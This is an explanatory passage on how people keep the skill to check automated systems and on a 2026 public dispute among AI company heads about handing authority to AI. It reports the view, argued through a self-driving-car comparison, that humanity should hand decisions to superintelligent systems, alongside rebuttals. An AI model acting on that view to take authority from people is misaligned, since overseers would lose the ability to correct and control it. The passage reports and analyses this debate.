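An organisation that relies on an automated checker also needs people who can take over if it fails. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) uses a model in which evidence from people and evidence from the checker add together. Suppose human checking and background information supply 4 units of evidence and the checker supplies 12. Together they miss 0.9% of errors of one particular size when false alarms are held at 5%. If human skill declines until the 4 units become 1, they miss 2.5%,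 an increase a manager might hardly notice. But if the checker then fails, people miss 74% of errors, compared with 36% if they had kept their skill.

### The dispute among AI leaders

In November 2026 the heads of leading AI companies argued in public about whether people should deliberately hand decisions to AI. Mills reported that some employees at Anthropic thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of this view compare it to self-driving cars. They argue that if the statistics show the machine is safer, insisting on a human driver leads to more deaths.

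Mills also quoted earlier remarks in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favoured turning "life-critical" decisions over to AI. But Amodei had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, rejected a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Anthropic said it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

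Amodei replied the same day. He called it absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He also accused rival leaders of "vibes-based" positioning (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). All these companies sell AI and have an interest in reassuring the public.

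Castro says the dispute involves two questions, whether machines should govern people and whether they should do more of people's work. The two are hard to separate in practice. An insurer may see deciding a claim as a task that software can do faster, while the patient sees a decision by someone with power over their treatment. A company could promise never to let AI govern anyone and still automate thousands of these decisions.

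The executives were also arguing mainly about formal authority. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's codebase in September. Anthropic's engineers keep the right to reject that code, but their control depends on how much of it they have the time and skill to question.
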